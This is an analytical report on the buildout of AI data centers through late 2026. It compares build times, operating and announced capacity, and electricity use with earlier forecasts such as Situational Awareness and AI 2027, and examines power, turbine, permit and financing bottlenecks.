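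### How long construction took

The table shows the time from the first visible land clearing or construction to the first running chips, and then to 1 GW of facility power.

| Site | Work began | First chips running | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | April 2024 | 4 months | never planned |
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | 8 months | 16 months |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | 16 months | 25 months |
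| Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | 16 months | 29 months (estimated) |
| Fairwater Atlanta | April 2023 | 30 months | not reached |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | July 2023 | 33 months | 58 months (projected) |
| Google New Albany | March 2021 | 38 months | not reached |
| Prometheus | April 2022 | 41 months | 63 months (projected) |
| Hyperion | December 2024 | 48 months (projected) | 48 months (projected) |

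The three sites that have reached 1 GW, counting Abilene, took between 1.3 and 2.4 years to do so. In its November 2025 list, Epoch AI gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years, using both measured and projected dates. In a newsletter headline that month, Epoch AI (2025) said that gigawatt sites can take two years or less to build. So far only Colossus 2 has reached 1 GW within two years, though New Carlisle missed that mark by little more than a month.

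The measured build times depend heavily on the starting date. DataCenterNews says that construction at New Carlisle began in September 2024, seven months after the first land clearing. Amazon took about 18 months from then. SpaceXAI had a head start at both Memphis sites because it used existing buildings. The figure for Prometheus is the least meaningful because Meta designed the site's oldest buildings before the AI boom. Meta cleared land for some of the northern tents in June 2025, and they were due to start 18 months later.

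Most of the build time comes before the first chips start running. Colossus 2 reached 1 GW eight months after that point, New Carlisle after nine months and Abilene after thirteen. Developers work on several buildings at once, so the later ones can open in quick succession.

These build times also mean that nearly all the very large sites running at the end of 2027 must already be under construction. A developer that started a 1 GW site today would finish in April 2028 if it matched the speed of Colossus 2, and in May 2029 if it matched Abilene's. The main faster option is to install the computers in an existing building, as SpaceXAI did with Colossus 1, but that gave it only about 200 MW in four months.

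### The projects that Situational Awareness mentioned

In 2024, Aschenbrenner named three projects as signs that the race to build had started: a 1 GW campus Amazon had bought beside a nuclear plant, a 1 GW cluster rumored to be under construction in Kuwait, and a rumored $100 billion cluster for Microsoft and OpenAI.

The $100 billion cluster was never built as a single site. Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO AI training data centers to be $10bn in 2026* describes the rumored facility as 5 GW and says Microsoft disputed the report. By then OpenAI was turning to a 1 GW site that Crusoe was building in Texas, which became Abilene. Microsoft and OpenAI are both spending on the rumored scale, but across many locations, and the largest planned site needs a little more than 2.5 GW.

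Neither of the other two projects is on the list of AI data centers that Epoch AI published in June 2026. Amazon's sites on that list are New Carlisle, Madison and Ridgeland, and the only site in the Gulf is Stargate UAE. The list is incomplete, so Amazon may well have built something beside the nuclear plant, perhaps for ordinary cloud computing. The Kuwaiti cluster probably doesn't exist, at least at 1 GW. Epoch would be unlikely to miss a cluster of that size, because it would be among the four largest AI sites in the world and its cooling equipment would be easy to see from above.

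### Announced and operating capacity

The table compares each project's announced or planned size with the facility power it had at the end of November 2026. It uses Epoch AI's projection for sites where the pages of company plans give no total.

| Project | Announced or planned | Source of the plan | Operating | Share operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, US sites | 10 GW | companies | 1.18 GW | 12% |
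| Hyperion | 5 GW | Meta | 0 | 0% |
| New Carlisle | 2.2 GW | Amazon | 1.24 GW | 57% |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 2.7 GW | Epoch AI | 0.44 GW | 16% |
| Colossus 2 | 2.1 GW | Epoch AI | 1.74 GW | 81% |
| Google, four main sites | 1.6 GW | Epoch AI | 1.3 GW | 82% |
| Prometheus | 1.2 GW | Epoch AI | 0.81 GW | 66% |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 0.76 GW | Epoch AI | 0.76 GW | 100% |

The three totals companies announced add up to 17.2 GW, of which 14 percent is operating. For the projects where the plan is Epoch AI's projection, the share is about 60 percent. The comparison is a little unfair to the companies, because Epoch AI counts only capacity it thinks is reasonably likely to be finished. A project with a low share may also still be on schedule. Stargate, for example, has until 2029 to reach 10 GW.

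Announcements have been fairly good evidence that construction will start. All seven US Stargate sites showed activity within 15 months of the original pledge. But announcements are much worse evidence of what is running at a given time, partly because companies use "operational" loosely. DataCenterNews reported that New Carlisle became "fully operational" in October 2025, when it had seven of 30 planned buildings and about 0.5 GW. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also called Fairwater Wisconsin "fully operational", according to Baxtel, though only one of its eleven planned buildings was running.

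Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW when a satellite image showed only about 350 MW of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The site probably had between 330 and 490 MW of facility power at the time. At the growth rate in Aschenbrenner's table, anyone who believed the announcement would have judged the site to be 7 to 11 months further along than it was.

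Press reports also contain errors. In September 2025, when only one building at Abilene was fully running, Constellation Research credited that campus alone with 5.5 GW, more than four times its planned size. Quartz (2026) wrote that five gigawatt-scale sites "are arriving this year", although Epoch AI had listed only likely dates. Musk wrote that SpaceX was connecting Colossus 2 to the grid, but The Nashville Focal's *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) then reported the connection as complete.

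Reported sizes are also hard to compare because Stargate's partners have quoted IT power for some sites and facility power for others. The developer of the Shackelford County site gives its size as 1.4 GW of IT power, which Epoch AI converts to about 2 GW of facility power.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on companies' milestones. The images help, but a finished building can stand idle for months. In April 2026, Epoch AI counted four running buildings at Abilene and put the site at 0.6 GW. Oracle's statement five days later showed that the real figure was about half that.

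Company statements are most useful when they are specific and carry legal weight, like Oracle's September report to investors on Abilene and SpaceX's S-1 filing on Colossus 2. Both let Epoch AI correct or confirm its estimates from overhead images.

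## How much electricity AI data centers use

At the end of 2026, the world's working AI data centers need about 44 to 50 GW of facility power at full load. That is well above the 29 GW in Dean's supplement to AI 2027 and somewhat above the 38 GW in the panel beside the story. AI 2027's figure of 33 GW for the United States is about right, and so is Aschenbrenner's forecast that AI would use electricity equal to 5 percent of US production.

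All the figures for actual use are estimates, because nobody meters AI's total electricity use. Researchers instead count chips or buildings and multiply by the power each one probably needs.

### Why 2.5 percent is more than half of 5 percent

For 2026, Situational Awareness forecasts that AI worldwide will use electricity equal to 5 percent of US generation, while AI 2027 forecasts that AI in the US alone will use 2.5 percent of total US generating capacity.

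US power plants produce 4,250 TWh of electricity a year, an average of 485 GW, which is 36 percent of their capacity. If AI drew 33 GW constantly, it would use nearly 7 percent of that production.

Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers use 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. The table assumes 70 percent to put the forecasts for 2026 on the same scale.

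| Forecast for 2026 | Peak | Average | Electricity in a year | Share of US production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, world | 35 GW | 24 GW | 212 TWh | 5.0% |
| AI 2027 panel, world | 38 GW | 27 GW | 233 TWh | 5.5% |
| Dean, world | 29 GW | 20 GW | 178 TWh | 4.2% |
| AI 2027 panel, US only | 33 GW | 23 GW | 202 TWh | 4.8% |

AI 2027 therefore expected the US alone to use almost as much electricity for AI as Aschenbrenner expected for the whole world. Aschenbrenner assumed that data centers run close to full power all the time, so 24 GW of capacity would be enough. The 35 GW peak in the first row is not his figure.

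### The world total at the end of 2025

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at full power at the same time would take about 30 GW, close to New York State's peak demand of 31 GW. It multiplied the number of chips of each model by that model's rated power, added up the results, and multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment.

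Epoch AI had released the sales data behind that estimate eight days earlier. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, which covered the release, reported that the chips needed "over 10 gigawatts", much less than the 30 GW estimate. The lower figure covers only the chips' own power use, and only 15 million H100e. The 30 GW estimate also includes a projection for the rest of 2025, when the total reached about 20 million.

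The multiplier of 2.5 is the least certain part of the 30 GW estimate. Epoch AI derived it from a data center of Nvidia GB200 servers and applied it to every kind of chip. For an H100 it gives 1,750 watts, which is more than the 1,400 watts SemiAnalysis estimated but less than the nearly 2,000 watts per chip that Colossus 1 needed in 2024. With the multiplier of about 2 that Epoch AI gives elsewhere, the world total would be 24 GW.

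If installation took three months, only about 16 million H100 equivalents were running by then, and they needed about 24 GW with the higher multiplier or 19 GW with the lower one.

Dean had forecast 15 GW. He expected world AI power to roughly double each year, so 30 GW is a year ahead of his forecast, 24 GW is eight months ahead and 19 GW is four months ahead.

The gap arose mainly because Dean underestimated how much power each chip needs, since the world stock of chips was only 12 percent above his forecast. He assumed 750 watts per H100e in 2025, while Epoch AI's 30 GW works out to almost 1,500. His starting figure of 1,000 watts for an H100 in a data center was already low, and he expected a B200 to need 1,700 watts. At the four Nvidia sites among today's five largest, one B200's worth of computing takes about 2,500 to 2,950 watts.

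In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected computing per watt to rise by 26 percent a year. That was, if anything, cautious, since Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives a rate of roughly 40 percent for AI hardware.

### The United States in 2025

The US figures for 2025 are hard to reconcile with the world total. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that EPRI, the power industry's research institute, prepared with Epoch AI, put US AI capacity at 5 GW in August 2025. In November, Epoch AI also put it at about 5 GW, or 1 percent of US power.

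The 5 GW figure for the US was almost certainly too low by the end of 2025. The US has about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power, which would be about 14 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by then. Five gigawatts would supply about 350 watts for each, but the chips alone need around 600. The figure may describe an earlier date, or average use instead of capacity. Taking 72 percent of the world estimates gives 14 to 22 GW for the US at the end of 2025.

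AI 2027 predicted that the US would add over 5 GW of AI power during 2025, and it was right by a wide margin. Assuming installation takes a quarter, the chips that started running that year added about 11.5 million H100 equivalents worldwide, including about 8.3 million in the US. At 1,100 watts per H100 equivalent, about the average for the large Nvidia sites, the US chips needed about 9 GW. They would have needed less than 5 GW only if each H100 equivalent used less than 600 watts, which would leave no power for cooling or networking.

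451 Research, part of S&P Global, forecast that the grid power supplied to US data centers of all types would rise by 11.3 GW in 2025, to 61.8 GW, according to MishTalk's *How Much Additional Power Will Data Centers Need by 2035?*. That total includes cryptocurrency mining. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) puts US data-center demand in 2025 at 31 GW, about half as much. One possible explanation for most of the gap is that 451 Research counts the power available to data centers and Goldman Sachs counts the power they draw.

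### The estimates for 2026

There are two ways to estimate the world total for the end of 2026, and they give similar answers.

The first estimate starts from the data centers that Epoch AI tracks, which have 20.4 GW of facility capacity and about 46 percent of the world's AI computing power. If the remaining data centers need as much power for the same computing, the world total is about 44 GW. The real figure could be higher, because smaller sites are more likely to have old, inefficient chips.

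The second estimate is based on chip sales. Chips sold by the end of 2025 need about 30 GW. Companies probably sold another 16.5 to 18.5 million H100e by the end of September 2026, early enough to be running by December. At 1,100 watts each, these add 18 to 20 GW, for a total of 48 to 50 GW. Using the lower multiplier for the older chips reduces the total to 42 to 44 GW, which is about the same as the estimate based on buildings.

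Counting every chip sold by the end of December, installed or not, gives 54 to 61 GW. This best matches Dean's method, because he multiplied his whole chip stock by a number of watts. But most readers would take a forecast of AI power to mean running data centers, so the table gives both figures.

| Forecast | Predicted | Chips running | All chips sold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, end of 2025 (Dean) | 15 GW | 19–24 GW | 24–30 GW | 4 to 12 months early |
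| World, end of 2026 (Dean) | 29 GW | 44–50 GW | 54–61 GW | 7 to 13 months early |
| World, end of 2026 (AI 2027 panel) | 38 GW | 44–50 GW | 54–61 GW | 3 to 8 months early |
| US, end of 2026 (AI 2027 panel) | 33 GW | 32–36 GW | 39–44 GW | on time to 5 months early |

The panel's 38 GW was more accurate than Dean's 29 GW because it implies about 950 watts per H100e instead of 700. AI 2027 underestimated the world total but overestimated the US share, so its errors partly cancel for the US. It placed 87 percent of the total there, while chip sales suggest 72 percent. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* uses Epoch AI's data on known chip clusters and finds a US share of 77.6 percent, which would raise the estimate of US capacity to between 34 and 39 GW.

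Aschenbrenner's forecast of 5 percent, or 212 TWh, is for electricity used over the whole year. On average, about 26 million H100e were running during 2026, far fewer than in December. At 1,300 watts each and 70 percent average use, they consumed about 207 TWh, or 4.9 percent of US production. Varying the power from 1,200 to 1,400 watts and the use from 60 to 80 percent gives a range of about 165 to 255 TWh. The forecast was therefore on time, give or take four or five months.

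Aschenbrenner's rough estimate of 1,000 watts per H100e, running constantly, came close to actual average use because two errors partly cancelled out. Real data centers need more power than that at their peak, but they spend much of the year below their peak. With a peak of 1,300 watts per H100e and an average load of 70 percent, average use is 910 watts.

In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (July 2026) estimated that AI used "tens of gigawatts" worldwide and a few percent of US power consumption, which fits these estimates. By the same method, AI in the US was using about 3.5 percent of the country's average electricity output at midyear, compared with 12 percent for air conditioning and 8 percent for lighting.

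### AI's share of all data-center electricity

Most official statistics cover all data centers, including the many that store files, run websites or process payments. The International Energy Agency (IEA) found that all data centers together used about 485 TWh worldwide in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). They used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and their use had grown by 12 percent a year since 2017, according to Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*.

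AI probably used 60 to 100 TWh of the 2025 total, or between an eighth and a fifth. That estimate assumes that an average of about 10 million H100e ran during the year, at 1,200 to 1,500 watts each and 60 to 80 percent use.

Growth rates provide a rough check on the estimate from chips. Universal Asset Owners' *The Power Wall* (2026), an investors' newsletter, reports that electricity use rose by about 50 percent at AI data centers in 2025 and by 17 percent at all data centers. All data centers used 415 TWh in 2024, so their use rose by about 70 TWh. Even if AI data centers accounted for the entire increase, they used at most about 140 TWh in 2024 and 210 TWh in 2025. If use at other data centers grew by 10 percent, AI data centers used about 110 TWh in 2025, just above the estimate from chips.

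The 50 percent growth is hard to reconcile with chip sales, though. AI computing power in operation more than tripled during 2025, and better efficiency can't explain a difference that large. The category may include many older servers that Epoch AI doesn't count, or new chips may have run well below their rated power. In the second case, the 207 TWh estimate for 2026 is too high.

In November 2026, the IEA projected that all data centers would use 1,000 TWh by 2030, with AI responsible for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Steady growth from 485 TWh to that level would mean about 560 TWh in 2026. The chip estimates imply that AI alone added around 125 TWh during the year, which would put the total above 600 TWh even if other data centers' use didn't grow. The IEA's figure for 2026 should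 help settle which estimate is closer.

### What other forecasters expected

Most of the other forecasts give figures for 2027, 2028 or 2030, so the 2026 values in this table assume steady percentage growth between the years each forecaster listed.

| Forecaster | What it covers | Forecast for 2026 | Estimated actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI and Epoch AI | AI, US | 9 GW | 32–36 GW |
| CSIS | generative AI, US | 11 GW | 32–36 GW |
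| AI 2027 panel | AI, US | 33 GW | 32–36 GW |
| Dean | AI, world | 29 GW | 44–50 GW |
| RAND | AI, world | 38 GW | 44–50 GW |
| Situational Awareness | AI, world | 212 TWh | 165–255 TWh |
| Berkeley Lab | all data centers, US | 254–360 TWh | about 300 TWh |

EPRI's forecast was the furthest off, even though EPRI had more recent data than either scenario. In an August 2025 paper, it forecast that US AI capacity would grow from 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030. The starting figure was probably too low, and tenfold growth in a little over five years is much slower than doubling every year. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that US AI data centers would need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, but their demand seems to have passed 30 GW about a year early. In July 2026, Ostrovsky wrote that US AI could reach 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continued.

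In *The AI Power Surge*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calculated power from investment. In its most aggressive scenario, US generative AI grows from 4 GW in 2024 to 84 GW in 2030. CSIS started from a realistic 1,400 watts per H100e but assumed that new chips would need only 249 watts by 2030. On that path, new chips in 2026 would need about 790 watts per H100e. The large Nvidia sites need 990 or more, so CSIS, like Dean, was too optimistic about efficiency.

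The research organization RAND came closer. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU, cites RAND's forecast of 68 GW worldwide by 2027. It also gives about 21 GW for 2025, apparently also worldwide, which is nearer to the actual figure than Dean's 15 GW. Growth at a constant percentage rate from 2025 to 2027 would give 38 GW for 2026, the same as the AI 2027 panel's figure.

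Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, made the official forecast that has held up best. According to Orrerie's *The Power Bill*, the laboratory found that US data centers of all kinds used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the country's electricity, and projected that they would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. AI in the US probably used about 150 TWh in 2026. If other data centers still use about 150 TWh, as they did in 2023, the total is around 300 TWh, near the middle of the laboratory's range. But the range is wide, and demand from all data centers is easier to forecast because so much of it already existed.

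CSIS also quotes the laboratory's 2028 projection as 74 to 132 GW. At 325 to 580 TWh a year, data centers would use only about half of that capacity on average. If AI data centers also ran at about half capacity, they would have used about 148 TWh in 2026, and Aschenbrenner's forecast would be about six months late.

AI 2027 and Situational Awareness therefore predicted AI's power demand in 2026 better than EPRI or CSIS did, and about as well as RAND. Their forecasts for later years also assume faster growth than EPRI's. AI 2027 predicts that AI will need about 60 GW worldwide at the end of 2027. If the current 44 to 50 GW keeps doubling every year, it will pass 60 GW between March and June 2027. Situational Awareness predicts that AI's share of US electricity production will double each year, from 5 percent in 2026 to 20 percent in 2028.

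## Where the power came from and what caused delays

Several of the largest AI sites now run partly on natural gas burned next to the data center, much as Aschenbrenner recommended in 2024. But gas plants have cost more than he expected, and the wait for turbines is much longer. Problems with power, equipment, permits and money have delayed many projects. Through 2026, these problems seem to have affected where companies built more than how much. Chip production probably limited the world's total computing power more than these problems did.

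### Aschenbrenner's case for gas

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner called power "probably the single biggest constraint" on supply. He thought it was already limiting 1 GW clusters, because the grid had little spare capacity and long-term contracts tied up most of the existing supply. He wondered when tech companies would start buying aluminum smelters to get their power contracts. US electricity generation had grown by barely 5 percent in a decade, and utilities expected only 4.7 percent more over the next five years.

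Dean's model for AI 2027 calculates power from the number of chips, so a shortage of electricity could not reduce the number of chips in the model.

Aschenbrenner proposed using natural gas. The Marcellus and Utica fields around Pennsylvania produced about 36 billion cubic feet a day. He estimated that this could generate just under 150 GW in ordinary generators, or 250 GW in combined-cycle plants, which use a gas turbine's hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. A 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in 10 months. The power plants would cost under $1,000 per kilowatt, or about $100 billion in total, and each would take about two years to build. The remaining barriers, which he called "entirely self-made", were climate pledges by governments and tech companies, slow permits, utility regulation and environmental reviews.

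By his own figures, 1,200 wells are too few for 100 GW. He assumed that each new well produces 0.01 billion cubic feet a day, so 1,200 wells would produce a third as much as the two fields and generate only 50 to 83 GW. Reaching 100 GW would take 1,440 to 2,400 wells, or 12 to 20 months of drilling. That is still fast, so the error weakens his argument only slightly. So far, the turbines have been the harder part, as he expected.

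### Turbine prices and waiting times

GE Vernova, one of the three largest turbine manufacturers, had 116 GW of gas equipment under contract in July 2026 and was taking reservations for 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). By October it had 122 GW under contract and had sold delivery slots for 2032, according to *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026). It shipped 5 GW in the third quarter and signed orders and reservations for 11 GW. At that rate of shipping, it would take about six years to fill its existing contracts.

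GE Vernova also expects to charge about 50 percent more per kilowatt for 2026 orders than for 2025 orders. That price covers the company's equipment, not a finished power plant.

Dean and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025) that the three largest manufacturers expected to earn $100 billion from about 100 GW of turbines over five years. That is about $1,000 per kilowatt for the turbines alone, more than Aschenbrenner allowed for the whole plant. They also put power generation at about 7 percent of a data center's cost. At Epoch AI's typical $30 billion per gigawatt, that is roughly $2,100 per kilowatt, more than twice Aschenbrenner's figure even before most of the latest price increase.

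AI is only part of the reason for the shortage. About 80 percent of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas customers are traditional buyers such as utilities, and 20 percent are buying for data centers. (The data centers' share of the gigawatts could be quite different.)

*Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Sonal Patel, 2026) reports that turbine manufacturers are now expanding and that the Italian company Ansaldo Energia has returned to the US market. But manufacturers have reason to be careful. Dean and Patel point out that they built new factories in the early 2000s expecting electricity demand to soar, and when it didn't, the overcapacity almost bankrupted them.

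Aschenbrenner's estimate of two years to build a combined-cycle plant may still be about right. But it doesn't include the wait for a turbine, which is about five years for anyone now joining GE Vernova's queue.

### Waiting for the grid

Data centers can instead buy power from the public grid. The utility or grid operator first studies whether its lines and power plants can serve the data center, and it often has to build a substation or new lines before it can deliver power. This process now takes 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). In October 2026, Goldman Sachs warned that the US grid was becoming AI's biggest bottleneck (Mills, 2026, *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*).

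Speculative requests account for much of the queue. In April 2026, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large new customers, nearly five times the state's record peak demand of about 85 GW. Data centers made up over 87 percent of the requested power. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW of data-center demand in Texas as "phantom", meaning they don't expect anyone to build the data centers. Developers often pursue many sites at once to see which can get power and permits first, so one real project can appear in several queues.

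Texas tried to filter out speculators with Senate Bill 6, which requires large customers to show that they control their site, pay at least $100,000 for a grid study, and accept that the grid operator can make them cut their power use. Speculative requests then slowed. The fee is tiny compared with the cost of a large data center, so the site requirement probably filters out more speculators than the fee does.

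The requirement to cut power use could matter even more, because a grid must be sized for the few hours a year when demand is highest and has spare capacity the rest of the time. Dean and Patel cite a Duke University study which found that the US grid could serve another 76 GW of data centers, more than all the world's AI data centers need today, if they agreed to reduce their use for 0.25 percent of the year, or about 22 hours.

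Generating capacity is also short in some places. PJM, which runs the grid across 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, held an auction in December 2025 for the capacity it would need from mid-2027, and the auction fell about 6.6 GW short. PJM's territory includes Northern Virginia, which has long been the world's largest data-center market.

Even a site with an approved grid connection needs transformers and switchgear, the equipment that changes the voltage and controls the flow of power. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that most critical items take more than a year to arrive. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold three to four years of production on their main product lines. Suppliers quote delivery times of three to five years for one transformer part, the tap-changer bushing, and a missing bushing can delay the whole transformer. New factories will increase supply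 slowly, and the one Hitachi Energy announced in South Boston, Virginia, in September 2025 isn't expected to open until 2028.

### How on-site generation works

Data centers with on-site generation receive gas by pipeline and turn it into electricity with turbines, engines or fuel cells. A site with no grid connection needs spare machines to cover breakdowns and maintenance, which raises the cost. Most of the largest projects therefore plan to use both grid and on-site power.

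Only 3 percent of the large data centers due in 2026 planned to rely entirely on their own power, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*. Projects with at least some on-site power make up fewer than 10 percent of announced facilities but nearly half of announced capacity, Patrizio (2026) reported in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*.

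The fuel is cheap compared with the chips. Aschenbrenner calculated that a cubic foot of gas generates about 0.13 kilowatt-hours. At $4 per thousand cubic feet, the fuel costs about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $270 million a year for a data center drawing a constant 1 GW. The chips in a 1 GW data center cost around $20 billion and, by Dean and Patel's estimate, lose their value in three years.

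SpaceXAI used gas turbines to start its Memphis sites before it had enough grid power. At Colossus 1, it ran turbines without an air permit, arguing that temporary turbines didn't need one. The NAACP, a civil rights group, threatened to sue, and in July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department gave the company a permit for 15 turbines. For Colossus 2, the company put about 900 MW of turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, months before Musk announced the site's new grid connection.

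Stargate Abilene depends much less on its own power plant. Its developer, Crusoe, has an air permit for about 360 MW of gas turbines there, less than a third of the 1.2 GW that the eight buildings need.

On-site power can also cause delays. At Meta's Hyperion, finished buildings are waiting for two gas plants. Meta is paying the utility Entergy to build and run the site's dedicated power plants.

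### The gas dispute in New Mexico

The best-documented permit dispute concerns the Stargate site in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, where Knuhtsen and colleagues followed the state and federal filings. The developers planned two separate gas plants with no grid connection. Federal air rules are much stricter for a plant that can emit 250 tons or more of nitrogen oxides a year, so the developers promised in their applications to keep one plant to 248.90 tons and the other to 249.97. State officials replied in December 2025 that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and that limits so close to the threshold would be hard to enforce.

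The turbine supply was also uncertain. The application for one plant listed 34 machines of two makes, "depending on availability for purchase". In March 2026, after about 7,155 public comments, the state ordered a hearing and postponed its decision from April to July. Oracle withdrew both applications on 27 April and applied to use Bloom Energy fuel cells, which should emit only about 37 tons a year.

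Fuel cells still need gas, and the site had no pipeline. The contract for a pipeline called for 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day, or roughly 400 million cubic feet. That would generate about 2.2 GW by Aschenbrenner's conversion, which matches the planned size of the site. The pipeline company, Transwestern, had agreed to start deliveries on 15 August 2026. In March, the State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In April, staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves interstate pipelines, objected that the state's historic preservation office hadn't approved the project. The deadline for fixing this passed in May, and FERC began a full review.

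Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. In September, it warned its partners that the power might be late but didn't change its schedule. Epoch AI projects that the campus will be completed in late 2028, and Knuhtsen and colleagues don't expect any power there until 2029.

This case supports Aschenbrenner's complaint about permits, since nobody disputes that the gas exists or that Oracle can pay for it. It doesn't support his complaint about climate pledges, because Meta, OpenAI's partners and SpaceXAI have all chosen gas, and pledges don't seem to have delayed any of them much.

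### How many projects were late or canceled

The most widely repeated claim is that up to half of the capacity due in 2026 would be late. It comes from the research firm Sightline Climate (2026), which tracked 777 projects larger than 50 MW, announced since 2024 and totaling 190 GW. About 16 GW of this was due in 2026, but Sightline found only 5 GW under construction. It found no visible progress on the other 11 GW, although such projects usually take 12 to 18 months to build. In July, another company, Currence, published an outlook with the same figures for the same number of projects, so the outlook shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

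정 (2026), in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*, cites the Financial Times for a regulatory-data company's broader count, which covers large US projects in 2026. Two groups count only the effects of local opposition. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* includes projects that opponents only delayed, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the group's second-quarter figures. Relae, a climate company, counts only projects that opponents stopped, according to Johnson (2026) in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*. McLaren (2026) reports Relae's estimate of their value in *Data center cancellations double*.

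| Counted by | What the count covers | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | 110 projects due in 2025, worldwide | 26% late | Latitude Media |
| Sightline Climate | 16 GW due in 2026, worldwide | 30–50% likely to be late | Sightline Climate |
| Regulatory-data company | large US projects, 2026 to October | at least 47 delayed, withdrawn or refused | 정 |
| Data Center Watch | local opposition, first quarter of 2026 | 75 blocked or delayed, $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
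| Data Center Watch | local opposition, second quarter of 2026 | 45 blocked or delayed, $68 billion | TechSpot |
| Relae | US local opposition, third quarter of 2026 | 16 stopped, $64 billion | McLaren |

The totals can't be added together because the same project can appear in several counts, or in the same count for more than one quarter if opponents keep delaying it.

Knuhtsen and colleagues strongly dispute Sightline's conclusion. They say the two largest hyperscalers alone have more than 5 GW under construction for themselves, and that Sightline's sample leans toward speculative projects that were never going to open in 2026. One example is Data City, which announced 5 GW in Texas with 300 MW to open in 2026, but satellite images show no construction. Over six months, Knuhtsen and colleagues changed their forecast for the end of 2026 by only about 1 percent for data centers that North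 American hyperscalers build themselves, and by less than 5 percent for space that others build and rent out. They sell a competing dataset, so they have an interest in discrediting the free ones.

Chip sales show that Sightline's sample doesn't represent the whole industry. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Sightline counted nearly 6 GW of new data centers worldwide in 2025. The AI chips that started running that year in the US alone needed about 9 GW. For 2026, the new chips need about 18 to 20 GW, more than Sightline's 16 GW would have provided even if every project had opened on time. Some chips went into older buildings or sites under 50 MW, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. Sightline's figures are better evidence about announcements, and they show that developers' opening dates are often wrong.

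### Construction, chips and money

Ordinary construction problems caused some of the delays. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 MW of a data center for the cloud company Nebius in four months. Late deliveries from suppliers added two months, and installing the cooling and electrical equipment added more. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the building took 10 to 11 months, which they still consider very fast. DataOne had promised 100 MW by the end of 2025, but only about 25 MW was running in mid-December.

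Dean and Patel think labor could become the most acute shortage, though they expect high salaries to draw in workers from other industries over the next few years. More than 5,000 people work on the 1.2 GW Abilene site. At that ratio, building 100 GW at once would take about 417,000 workers. The US has about 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers.

New chips can also force changes to a building. Core Scientific, which was building a site in Denton, Texas, for CoreWeave, blamed part of its delay on a redesign of Nvidia's GB200 servers, along with permits and bad weather. It had promised CoreWeave 250 MW across several sites by the end of 2025. At the end of October, satellite images of Denton showed several buildings without cooling equipment.

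Financing problems became more visible in the fall of 2026. CoreWeave's shares fell 23.6 percent in one week in October, some bonds in the sector were trading at distressed prices, and two data-center companies postponed or shelved plans to sell shares to the public, according to 정. Anthropic could cancel a $45 billion contract with the British company Nscale if Nscale couldn't finance its West Virginia data center or missed the delivery deadline. These signs of trouble at newer builders came too late to explain much of the delay in 2026. They could matter more for 2027 and 2028, because AI companies rushing to get computing power signed contracts with many inexperienced developers.

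### Local opposition

Opposition from residents has grown quickly. Relae counted 16 stopped projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments rejected seven of the 16 and blocked four more with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Residents' complaints include electricity bills, water use and secrecy.

The $64 billion value of these projects is hard to convert into power because the developers' figures may leave out the chips, which account for 60 to 70 percent of the cost. At $30 billion per gigawatt, the projects total about 2 GW if chips are included and could total 5 to 7 GW if they are not. Even the higher estimate is small compared with the queue in Texas, though substantial compared with what the industry builds in a year.

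Few of these projects would have opened in 2026 anyway, because opponents usually win at the zoning stage, before a developer has ordered equipment or arranged a grid connection. Knuhtsen and colleagues found the same pattern with moratoriums, or temporary bans on new data centers. None of the four Indiana counties that had enacted them by April 2026 had any data centers. Developers had planned less than 5 MW in Maine, where the legislature passed a statewide ban that the governor vetoed.

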